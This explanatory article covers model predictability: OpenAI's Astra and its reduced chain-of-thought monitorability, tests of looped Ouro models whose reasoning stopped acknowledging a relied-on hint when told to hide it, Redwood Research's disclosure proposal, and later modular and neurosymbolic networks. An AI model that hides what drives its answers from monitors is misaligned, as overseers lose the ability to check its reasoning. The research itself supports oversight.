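OpenAI ran such tests and reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how much an observer can learn about the model's behavior from its reasoning. A second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about it, such as whether a hint had changed the answer or which steps Astra had taken, and the researchers compared its judgments with the known facts. Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When both models wrote at length, the gap mostly closed, though it persisted in two of the test sets. An observer who saw only the actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

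Astra also needs less written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on competition mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. It rated the problems' difficulty in minutes and found that Sol solved half the problems at a difficulty of 3.6 minutes, while Astra did so at 30.9 minutes. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

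Korbak attributed the drop in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence", not to architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI makes a narrower claim about architecture. It is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in a related measure, how well Astra follows instructions about the form of its reasoning.

On September 6, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. They are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) lets them do more without written reasoning.

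Looping isn't on this list, but more passes could also reduce the number of written steps a model needs, as better pretraining does. We therefore can't tell which of the two is responsible just from seeing that Astra writes less. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability alone is an unlikely explanation because the drop is too large for the trend. Based on Astra's general ability, its author would have expected a figure of 5 to 9 minutes on the mathematics test, not 30.9. That estimate is extrapolated by eye, and a change in training data or methods could also explain the gap. Training the same model with and without the loop would test this directly, but only OpenAI could do that for Astra.

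### Changing the number of passes in Ouro

Outside researchers can run a version of this experiment on small open models. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang studied Ouro, a model family from the Chinese company ByteDance that normally makes four passes per token but can make more. They compared four, six and eight passes using the same weights.

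In five of the eight sets of questions, the researchers asked each question with and without a hint, the correct answer presented as the user's guess. Another model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. At least half of its correct answers with the hint must then be due to the hint. If the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 30% of all its correct answers with the hint, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Scores can't exceed 100%.

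The declines were clearest when the prompt also included an instruction not to mention the hint. The table gives the 1.4-billion-weight Ouro model's scores with that instruction.

| Questions | Four passes | Eight passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five sets stayed fairly stable. At eight passes, the model more often used the user's guess to check its own work or left the guess out.

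Greater capability doesn't explain these declines well. The model's average accuracy across all eight sets barely changed, from 66.7% to 67.2%, and it fell on the logic and engineering questions. Shorter output doesn't explain them either, since the average length grew from 3,745 to 4,177 tokens. Ouro is therefore a poor guide to Astra, whose reasoning became less informative mainly because it became shorter. But Ouro's results do show that an engineer who has checked how much a looped model's reasoning reveals at four passes can't assume it reveals as much at eight, even with identical weights.

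The reasoning of looped models was not systematically less readable than that of ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When all the models were given the same instruction, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.8% and the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without the instruction, it scored 81.4%, higher than all six. The models also differed in training data and ability, and one looped model can't represent the whole class. Still, a forecaster who knew only that a model was looped would have had no good reason to expect less readable reasoning.

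### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

Most of the September dispute was about facts available to OpenAI but not to its critics. On September 10, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research suggested a remedy in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). AI companies would publish the approximate opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes for internal use. An outside body would verify the figures. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough, so it wouldn't need to see the designs. A company could also state depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, much as Pachocki did with GPT-4, but with a published method.

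Because depth is only a proxy, companies would also share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months. They would let outside experts run their own tests and publish the results. Redwood Research wants these experiments to measure, where possible, how easily people can understand and predict a model's behavior. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

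Redwood Research thinks the proposal is worthwhile even though it would reveal some intellectual property. Outsiders could use the disclosures to check a claim like Pachocki's. If companies also disclosed how deep a model could run after slight retraining, outsiders could answer Greenblatt's question about the dial. The proposal does not set a maximum depth. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes, but *Astra is hard to monitor* criticizes the company for not saying what the limit is.

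## Networks built from separate modules

A modular network divides a problem among its modules instead of reusing the same layers for every step. Each module receives only some of the information, and a later step combines their outputs.

Designers hope that a modular network will handle new combinations of familiar things, an ability called compositional generalization. Suppose objects come in 50 colors and 50 shapes, which makes 2,500 combinations. If one module learns colors and another learns shapes, the network may only need to see each color and each shape a few times. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) defines a strict test of this ability, in which a model trains on some sequences of known functions and is then tested only on sequences it didn't see in training.

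### Adding the outputs of two modules

Suppose a hospital measures a side effect on a numerical scale. Patients who take neither of two drugs score 2, those who take only the first score 5, and those who take only the second score 7. In symbols, f(0,0) = 2, f(a,0) = 5 and f(0,b) = 7. A network has one module for each drug and adds their outputs. If it fits these three measurements exactly, the first drug always adds 3 and the second always adds 5, so its prediction for a patient who takes both is

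f(a,b) = 2 + 3 + 5 = 10

This prediction meets all three standards of predictability. Retrained copies may divide the starting value of 2 differently between their modules, but they all output 10. Anyone can forecast that output and prove it with the calculation above. An ordinary network that fits the same three measurements could output any number for the combination.

Now suppose the drugs interact, which adds another 4 to the score of a patient who takes both. The correct score is 14, but the network still predicts 10. Testing more patients on single drugs can't reveal the mistake, because the interaction only has an effect when a patient takes both. Testing a few patients on both drugs would reveal it, since the network couldn't fit all four measurements.

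### Inputs that never appeared together

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested a more flexible design. Two modules each process one input, and shared layers then process the combined result, so the network can represent some interactions. In one task, the network had to learn a smooth hill, exp(−2(x² + y²)). The training points included positive and negative values of each input, but x and y always had the same sign. In the test points, they had opposite signs.

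The researchers compared this design with a fully connected network of the same size and with a "bottleneck" network, which had the same shape as the modular network but mixed the two inputs in its first layer. The modular network's error on the test points was nearly as low as on the training points, while the other two did much worse on the test points. Each module had learned to square its input, apart from a change of scale and a constant, which is the right way to divide up this function. The modular design also did best on functions built from random waves.

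These averages leave out some failures. Of 20 modular copies trained on the hill, two or three learned a different function that fitted the training data equally well. In a simple version of that function, each module squares its input but keeps the sign, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and −0.5 becomes −0.25. The shared layers add these values and ignore the sign of the total. At (0.5, 0.5) the total is 0.5 and the output is exp(−1), or about 0.37, which is correct. At (0.5, −0.5) the total is 0, so the output is 1 instead of 0.37.

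Qian and colleagues dropped the five highest and five lowest errors from each group of 20 before averaging, so the averages exclude these copies. No copy of the other two designs had an error far from its group's average. The modular design was usually much more accurate, but an engineer who trained a single copy would have had a 10 to 15% chance of getting a bad one and couldn't have told from the held-out score.

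### Finding the right division

In that experiment, the designers specified how the network would divide the task. Qian and colleagues also found a way for an ordinary network to learn the division during training. They added random noise to each unit, with more noise for more active units, and the network developed separate channels for inputs that didn't affect each other. Penalizing active units with strong outgoing connections had the same effect.

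However, the amount of data this required grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an input doesn't affect some output, a network needs training examples that lie close together, and these become rare when there are many inputs. If a function of one input takes m examples to learn, learning the division among D inputs takes roughly D × mᴰ examples. With m = 10 and four inputs, that is 40,000 examples, while a network with the division built in could learn from about 10.

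Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied an idealized model of learning in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. In this model, an ordinary network needs exponentially more data as the number of inputs grows, but a modular network whose structure suits the task needs no more data, provided that each module receives only a small summary of the input.

Real modular networks did not perform this well. One task used the sum of several wavy functions, each of which depended on a different weighted sum of the inputs. Each module had to learn the right weighted sum. A plain modular network that started from random weights did worse than an ordinary network, even though the modular structure matched the task.

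The researchers therefore added a step before normal training. It searches for weighted sums that allow small weights to fit the data, because the wrong sums should require larger weights. With this step, the modular network beat both of the others. The table shows how the three networks did on two further tasks. In the second, they had to classify six small photographs at once, and the test used only combinations of classes absent from training.

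| Network | Error on a nonlinear version of the wave task | Photographs classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.302 | 42.6% |
| Plain modular | 0.555 | 45.3% |
| Modular with the added step | 0.393 | 49.9% |

The photograph results are weaker evidence for compositional generalization than they seem. When Boopathy and colleagues also allowed familiar combinations in the test, each network scored only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher. New combinations were therefore barely harder than familiar ones, even for the ordinary network. The modular networks led mostly because they were better at recognizing photographs in general.

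### Why modules may not specialize

Even when a designer chooses a network's modules, training determines what each one does. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically when modules take on separate jobs. One example has eight objects, each large or small, square or round, and red or blue, and each with its own position. A network can learn to respond to size, shape and color, or it can memorize the right response for each position.

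A network that uses only the three features can learn the correct responses from three suitable examples, and four objects picked at random are enough 91% of the time. A network that relies on position has to be trained on all eight objects.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that, for a family of such tasks, an ordinary deep linear network, which can only multiply and add, always relies partly on position. Giving the two kinds of output separate modules helps, but a module that still receives the positions will use them. A module specialized fully only if the designer withheld all position information from it.

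As an example of this difficulty, they describe a module meant to detect red. If many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris, it may learn to detect the Ferrari logo. When another part of the system later uses this module to find a red ball, the module will look for features of a car.

They also tested a nonlinear network on pictures of three handwritten digits. The network had to name each digit and the whole number, so the labels for one picture might be 4, 0, 7 and 407. When the same layers handled both jobs, learning the whole numbers made the network worse at naming digits in new pictures. When each job had its own layers, the error on digits was close to zero for both training and test pictures.

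*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) used data generated from known rules to compare ordinary modular networks with an ideal one in which each module handled its own rule. Specialization helped most when there were many rules, but ordinary training was also worst at producing it in those cases.

The number of layers in each module can matter too. In another of Qian and colleagues' experiments, when modules had only one layer, part of their work was done in the shared layers. With two or more layers per module, the work was mostly done in the modules, even when the shared part was deeper.

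More recent methods encourage specialization during training. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes modules that compete to process images. The modules divided the images into meaningful groups without a loss of accuracy, and two copies trained from different seeds produced similar groupings. This agreement across training runs is encouraging, but two copies are very few. The paper also says its results aren't enough to show that the network as a whole computes in a modular way.

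It can also be hard to tell which part of a modular design makes it work. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) built a network whose modules exchange information when their internal rhythms align. It beat the other models by 5.1 percentage points in the hardest test of unfamiliar cases. But a version that directed messages by content instead did equally well, so the benefit seems to come from having modules rather than from synchrony.

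### A condition that guarantees correct answers

Yuanpeng Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a condition under which a network that answers every training example correctly must also answer every new combination correctly. Li verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The condition has three parts:

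- The network's parts must be connected in the same way as the steps of the task.
- Each internal value must be unambiguous, so it can't stand for two different intermediate results.
- Each intermediate result must have only one internal value, so the network can't keep irrelevant differences.

The theorem also assumes that each step in the task's true solution will later receive only inputs it already received in training.

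Li illustrates the condition with a task that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The first step compares the first two inputs and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second step compares that result with the third input in the same way.

| Three inputs | Result of first step | Answer | Used for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Training |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Training |
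| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Training |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | Training |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Training |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | Test |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | Test |

In training, a first input of 1 always comes with a third input of 1. If the network's first part gives the pair 1, 0 its own internal value, the second part has never received that value with a third input of 0, so the training data don't determine its answer. But if the pairs 1, 0 and 0, 1 share an internal value, as the third part of the condition requires, the second part has already received that value with a third input of 0 in the second row of the table, and it will correctly answer 1.

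Li trained 25 copies of each of several networks. Every copy of the network that met the whole condition got both test cases right. Li had trained this network with added noise and a penalty on large internal values to remove irrelevant differences. Every copy of a network with the right structure but without the noise or the penalty got both test cases wrong, as did every copy of an ordinary network.

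There are only two possible answers, so all 25 ordinary copies must have given the same wrong ones and therefore met the standard of agreement perfectly.

The training data matter as much as the structure. When Li removed the third and fourth rows, every copy of the network again failed both tests. The four remaining training rows also fit a simpler rule, that the answer equals the second input, which gives the wrong answer in both test cases.

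Li calls the condition both necessary and sufficient for guaranteeing correct answers, but a network that doesn't meet it may still happen to answer correctly. The argument that it is necessary assumes that a network's answers can't be guaranteed unless the inputs to each of its parts appeared in training, or an equivalent restriction applies.

### Who could check the condition

The first part of the condition requires someone to know the true steps of the task, including for inputs not yet seen. Designing Altabaa and colleagues' loop required similar knowledge, which people have for arithmetic but not for recognizing a tumor or driving through fog. Where people know the steps, a programmer could often write them as explicit rules without training a network. Li acknowledges that such knowledge is hard to get for realistic tasks and gives this as one reason for not testing the theory on them.

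If people agree on the steps, a developer or outside auditor with access to the weights and training data could check the other two parts by comparing the network's internal values with the true intermediate results. The guarantee would still depend on the assumed steps being right. In the hospital example, a pharmacologist with evidence from elsewhere that the two drugs don't interact would be best placed to check those steps.

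Engineers could more easily record which inputs each module received in training and raise an alarm when a module receives a new one. This would catch some cases that the guarantee doesn't cover, but not the patient who takes both drugs, because each module received its own drug in training.

### Reusable steps in language models

Training may also produce reusable pieces in a language model without built-in modules for them. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe written reasoning as a combination of skills, such as adding two numbers, and routing, which determines the earlier results that the next step uses. They proved that the pattern of a model's written reasoning is enough to identify these pieces under certain conditions, including that different choices leave different traces in the text. They also proved that the pieces can be combined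 consistently in a new problem if training included a compatible example of each way they must connect.

They tested this with 24 invented functions that transform strings of text. They first trained a model to imitate worked solutions that applied three functions, then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. The table shows its accuracy on new problems with four functions.

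| Practice after imitation | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.8% |
| One function at a time | 14.8% |
| Three functions together | 42.6% |

The model benefited far more from practice at connecting the functions than from equally long practice at each one. In another experiment, the researchers left eight functions out of the practice stage. Adding them back one at a time did little to restore accuracy on longer problems, but adding back problems that combined them with other functions restored much of it.

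Such gaps barely showed in accuracy on familiar problems. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of the imitation stage but included them in the later practice, the model's final accuracy was 96% instead of 98% on familiar three-function problems, and 36% instead of 55% on new ones.

They also looked for reusable reasoning steps in two versions of Qwen3-4B, an openly available model, on 643 mathematics problems. The version trained with reinforcement learning used a greater variety of short sequences of steps. This is consistent with it recombining steps more freely, but it doesn't show that the model contains separate modules.

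The theory suggests a way to forecast failures. Someone could list the connections between steps that appeared in training and expect trouble when a new problem needs one that isn't on the list. Kong and colleagues compared average scores rather than forecasting results on individual problems. A model might also fail when every connection it needs is on the list, since even the model that had practiced combining functions failed on more than half of the new four-function problems.

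## Neurosymbolic systems: explicit rules on learned perception

In a neurosymbolic system, a programmer writes the known steps of a task as explicit rules and trains a network only for the part that nobody can write down, such as recognizing a handwritten digit.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A network turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into concepts that each have a few possible values. One concept might be a digit from 0 to 9, and another whether a red light is present. A written rule or program then turns the concepts into a decision. The training data usually contain only the raw inputs and the correct decisions, because having people label every concept is expensive.

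### Adding two handwritten digits

In a standard test of these systems, the input is a pair of handwritten digits and the correct answer is their sum. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. DeepProbLog, a well-known neurosymbolic programming language, then calculates the probability of each sum s by adding up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that give it:

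P(sum = s) = total of P(first digit = a) × P(second digit = b) over all pairs with a + b = s

Suppose both images are hard to read. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Four pairs are possible:

- 3 + 3 = 6, with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- 3 + 5 = 8, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- 5 + 3 = 8, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
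- 5 + 5 = 10, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

The probability of 8 is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so the system answers 8. It can't answer 7, because none of these pairs adds up to 7. If a training example is labeled with the sum 8, training raises the total probability of the pairs that add up to 8, but the label doesn't identify the correct pair.

Some neurosymbolic systems use the rule only in training. The semantic loss, for example, is a training penalty for concepts and decisions that break the rule. After training, the network makes decisions without the rule, and Marconato and colleagues point out that it may break the rule on new inputs. DeepProbLog applies the rule every time it runs, so its decision always follows from the rule and some reading of the input to which the network gives nonzero probability. This bound has been proved for any network weights.

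### Why advocates expect rules to generalize

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that standard neural networks can't reliably extend a rule to new cases. As Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) summarize his argument in *Exactness at Inference*, a network that represents each item by numbers fitted to that item in training can't apply a rule about all items to one it has never encountered. For example, a network that has learned a separate list of numbers for each person in a family tree has no list for a new baby, so it can't work out who the baby's grandparents are. The written rule "a parent's parent is a grandparent" applies to the baby as soon as someone enters the parents' names. Ordinary networks sometimes develop symbol-like mechanisms in training, but a written rule is there from the start.

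A written rule also covers every combination of concepts, including those absent from training, and anyone can read it. In their review *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) add that a person can trace each decision back to the concepts behind it and correct those concepts. If a system answers 8 because it read a 3 and a 5, a person can check the images to see whether it misread one. They acknowledge that the rule doesn't explain how the network arrived at the 3.

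The rule itself meets all three standards of predictability, because it is identical in every retrained copy and anyone can calculate its result in advance and prove limits on that result. Whether the whole system is predictable therefore depends on the concepts the network supplies.

### Longer sums and more disks

Marra and colleagues call the results on unfamiliar inputs encouraging but note that they come from highly structured tasks. One of their examples is Neural Logic Machines, which learned to solve sorting and graph problems from small cases and then handled larger ones. Another, from Liu, Xu and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training* (2023), learns the rules as well as the perception.

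Liu and colleagues trained their system to add pairs of three-digit numbers shown as images, then tested it on longer numbers. They built in the procedure of working column by column from the right and carrying information forward, but didn't supply the rules of addition. They compared the system with an LSTM, with a DNC (a network that can write to a separate memory) and with DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rules. An answer counted only if the whole sum was right.

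| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% |
| DNC | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% |
| DeepProbLog with the correct rules | 89.7% | 80.9% | Ran out of time |
| Liu and colleagues' system | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% |

The new system's accuracy fell on longer numbers mainly because it misread digits. Adding two 5-digit numbers involves reading 10 images, and adding two 20-digit numbers involves reading 40. If the network reads each image correctly 99.07% of the time and the rules are right, the system should get 91% of the 5-digit sums, 83% of the 10-digit sums and 69% of the 20-digit sums. These figures almost exactly match its actual accuracy. With digit images from the training set, which the network had already learned to read, accuracy on 20-digit sums was 91.9%.

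So someone who knew only the 5-digit score could have forecast the others by squaring it for each doubling in length. The same method would have predicted 44% for the LSTM on 20-digit numbers, well above its actual 35.1%. The LSTM evidently became less reliable per digit as the numbers grew, like MR-Loop on longer problems. But the method works fairly well for the DNC, which scored 57.1% against a forecast of 59.0%, so explicit rules aren't the only way to get a predictable decline. The DNC was also the most consistent across ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points on 20-digit numbers, compared with 3.1 for the neurosymbolic system.

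The researchers also used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pillars and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The systems had to predict the best next move from a picture. They were trained on puzzles with five disks and tested on puzzles with seven or nine. The neurosymbolic system was right 86.1% of the time, the LSTM 79.3% and the DNC 66.7%. The best move depends only on how the top disks compare in size, so a system that has found this rule can ignore the extra disks underneath. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) reports a similar success, with 98.7% accuracy at deciding whether a sequence of 20 images contained an odd number of 1s, after training on sequences of four.

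DeepProbLog's failure to finish the 20-digit sums shows a drawback of exact calculation. Forty digit images have 10⁴⁰ possible readings. DeepProbLog avoids listing them one by one by first converting the rules into a more compact form, but Marra and colleagues note that this form can itself grow exponentially. Approximate methods are faster, but they are less accurate or give weaker guarantees.

### The argument that inference must be exact

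Rocha and colleagues argue that exact calculation is essential because a model generalizes beyond its training data only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. For example, a ReLU network that learned y = x² becomes inaccurate outside its training range, while the formula x² is correct everywhere. An approximation may still help to find the formula during training, as long as the model doesn't depend on the approximation afterwards.

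Logic Tensor Networks, a widely used neurosymbolic design, contain logic but fail this criterion because they pass an unfamiliar object through fitted networks and then combine the outputs with approximate versions of "and" and "or". Differentiable inductive logic programming meets the criterion because it uses a network-like search to find a rule and then runs only the rule. In one case, it learned from the integers 0 to 6 and produced a program that works for integers of any size.

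Most systems combine exact rules with fitted parts. According to Rocha and colleagues, an output inherits the limits of every fitted part that helps compute it. DeepProbLog, for example, adds digits exactly, but it relies on a neural network to read them. Given the letter S, the network must still spread its probability over the ten digits. It may well give 5 the highest probability, and the system will then calculate a sum from a digit that wasn't in the input.

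Rocha and colleagues tested the idea on the function sin(x² + y²), using 1,200 training points near the center and test points farther out. A program that searches through possible formulas found the right one. At more than half of the distant points, the formula's repeating pattern linked the answer to values covered in training. The formula's error at those points was about 10⁻¹⁶, while six neural networks together had an error of 4.43, even though the function's values stay between −1 and 1. The networks' predictions differed from one another by only about a quarter of their error, so their partial agreement made them look more accurate than they were.

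The search succeeded because its list of operations included the sine. When the researchers removed the sine, the program returned a wrong formula without a warning, although anyone who checked would have seen that it fit the training data poorly. Even a wrong formula is wrong in the same way everywhere, and a person can read it. Rocha and colleagues accept that a person supplied the right structure in advance in the successful architectures they examine, much as Xu and colleagues did when they built the minimum into their shortest-route networks.

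Their criterion is more useful for deciding which outputs can be guaranteed than for predicting how accurate a network will be. They acknowledge that a fitted network may score highly on some unfamiliar inputs without being exact. An engineer who needs 95% accuracy in fog would still have to test the network in fog.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Even with a perfect rule, a problem in the concepts can go unnoticed. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyzes "reasoning shortcuts", in which a system gives correct answers although its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

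The simplest example uses two handwritten bits and the XOR rule, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The swap doesn't change whether two bits match, so every XOR answer is still right. Now suppose an engineer reuses the network with the AND rule, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1.

| True bits | Network's reading | XOR answer | Correct XOR | AND answer | Correct AND |
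| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system gets two of the four AND cases wrong, although the AND rule is correct and the images are of the same kind as before. More XOR training would not have prevented this, because the swapped reading already fits every possible XOR example.

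van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 copies of such a system. All 20 learned XOR, but 11 of them had swapped the bits. The copies agreed on the task they were trained for, yet with the AND rule nine would be right every time and the other 11 would fail on half of the cases. This is underspecification again, but now it affects the concepts between the input and the answer.

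Whether a shortcut exists depends on the rule. If the system has to output the sum of the two bits, the swap turns 0 + 0 into 2, and training will correct it. With three bits, swapping all of them reverses the XOR answer, so a network that reads every bit the same way can't use the swap there either. Marconato and colleagues tested three neurosymbolic methods on the three-bit task, with 30 successful copies of each. Every copy learned a shortcut when its network could process the bits together, and none did when the network had to process them separately. The same restriction eliminated shortcuts on digit addition, where between 83% and 100% of copies had learned them without it.

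That protection depended on training data that included every combination. In another experiment, the researchers kept the restriction but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, in which both digits were even or both were odd. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Logic Tensor Networks got nearly all the sums right, scoring 98.1, but misidentified nearly all the digits, scoring 0.3.

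### Pedestrians and red lights

The same confusion could be dangerous in a car. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a car whose network labels pedestrians as red lights will still stop at the right times, and even a training set with every possible traffic scene would not expose the error.

Marconato and colleagues imagine that engineers then use the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. The network labels a pedestrian in the road as a red light, so the ambulance's rule allows it to continue, and it drives on. Checking the explanations for the original car's decisions might have revealed that it stopped for red lights that weren't there, which checking the decisions alone would not have shown.

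An engineer could prove that the vehicle always stops when the pedestrian concept is active, but that would not help here, because the proof covers the concept and not people in the road. If the concept stays inactive when someone crosses, the vehicle doesn't stop, even though the proof is still valid.

Signs of the problem appear with real driving images. The researchers trained DeepProbLog on the BDD-OIA dataset, where the system uses rules over 21 concepts to choose among actions such as stopping and turning. Across ten copies, the F1 score averaged 71.4 for actions, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 39.4 for concepts, with a standard deviation of 6.2. The copies chose actions about equally well, but the quality of their concepts varied widely.

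### The cost of correct concepts

The most direct remedy is to have people label the concepts in the training data. On the driving images, this improved the concepts considerably but made the actions slightly worse. The table also includes a method that needs no extra labels and trains the network to use all the values of each concept.

| Training method | Action score | Concept score |
| --- | --- | --- |
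| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Push to use all concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Even with concept labels, concept scores were far from perfect, partly because some labels were poor. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. A network that processes objects separately needs labels for fewer combinations, because what it learns about one object carries over to others, but the objects in a street scene have to be found first.

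Labeling only a few typical examples of each concept takes less work. Marconato and colleagues report that this removed the shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes but not in the driving data.

Another option is to train the system on a second task that uses the same concepts. Two digits that add up to 5 could be 1 and 4 or 2 and 3, but if their product is 6, they must be 2 and 3. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, systems trained on addition alone had a concept score of essentially zero, and those trained on multiplication alone scored between 38 and 78. Training on both raised every method's score to at least 98. This approach requires finding a second task that separates the confused concepts and getting labels for it.

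Changing the rules can help without any labels. If a designer adds a rule that a light can't be red and green at once, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will break it when a pedestrian appears beside a green light. But a designer can't sensibly add such a constraint to the rules of arithmetic. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports that extra background knowledge improves the concepts only if it resolves an ambiguity that the labels leave. Takemura and Inoue (2026) found in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* that the way a designer connects the rules to the network also matters.

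If better concepts are impractical to obtain, engineers can still find out which concepts not to trust, for example by training several copies of the system and comparing their concepts rather than their answers. Copies trained on XOR would disagree about every bit, so the engineer would know not to reuse their concepts for AND.

A single network can also represent this uncertainty, but only if it assigns probabilities to the two bits together. If it assigns them to each bit separately and gives 0 and 1 equal probability, all four pairs have a probability of 0.25, so it can no longer answer XOR. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network that assigns probabilities to whole pairs. When the bits differed, it gave 0.5 to "0, 1" and 0.5 to "1, 0", so the XOR answer was certain even though the individual bits were not.

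Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training. If a network reads each bit in the same fixed way, it has four options for XOR: read the bits correctly, swap them, call everything 0 or call everything 1. The last two always give an XOR answer of 0, so training rules them out, and the swap is the only shortcut left. Marconato and colleagues describe a program that estimates the number of shortcuts in larger tasks from the rules and the combinations in the training data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of pedestrians and red lights, and studies when the rules leave only the intended reading. Engineers can't use this number to predict which reading a particular copy will adopt, but it is a useful forecast of the ways copies could go wrong.

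### A free generator with a strict checker

In a different kind of neurosymbolic system, the network's output is unconstrained, and a separate program accepts or rejects it. Marra and colleagues mention AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs, and language-model agents that work with Lean, the proof checker that Li used. Lean applies the same checks to a proof whoever or whatever wrote it.

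In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely efficient programs can approximate the best answers to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with a formal version for Lean, a proof checker. A month later, Lean also accepted OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths between the corners of high-dimensional shapes. Mathematicians can rely on these results without knowing how the model found them or whether it would find them again.

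Software engineers can use the same approach. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Experts had previously needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4.

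A checker gives a proved bound on everything it accepts, but it doesn't make the generator easier to predict. Suppose one copy of a model can prove 60% of the theorems in a collection and another can prove 5%. Every proof that Lean accepts from either copy is valid, but a user with one theorem to prove can't tell in advance whether either copy will succeed, how long it will take or what the proof will look like. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI proof invents a completely new construction.

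The bound is also limited to the property that someone wrote down. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error. It covers only single-threaded programs on inputs up to a set size, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of fault. A badly chosen property can even let a useless result through. Marra and colleagues describe a system that is given three images of digits and has to satisfy only one condition, that the first two digits add up to the third. The system can read every image as 0, and a checker for that condition would always accept this because 0 + 0 = 0.

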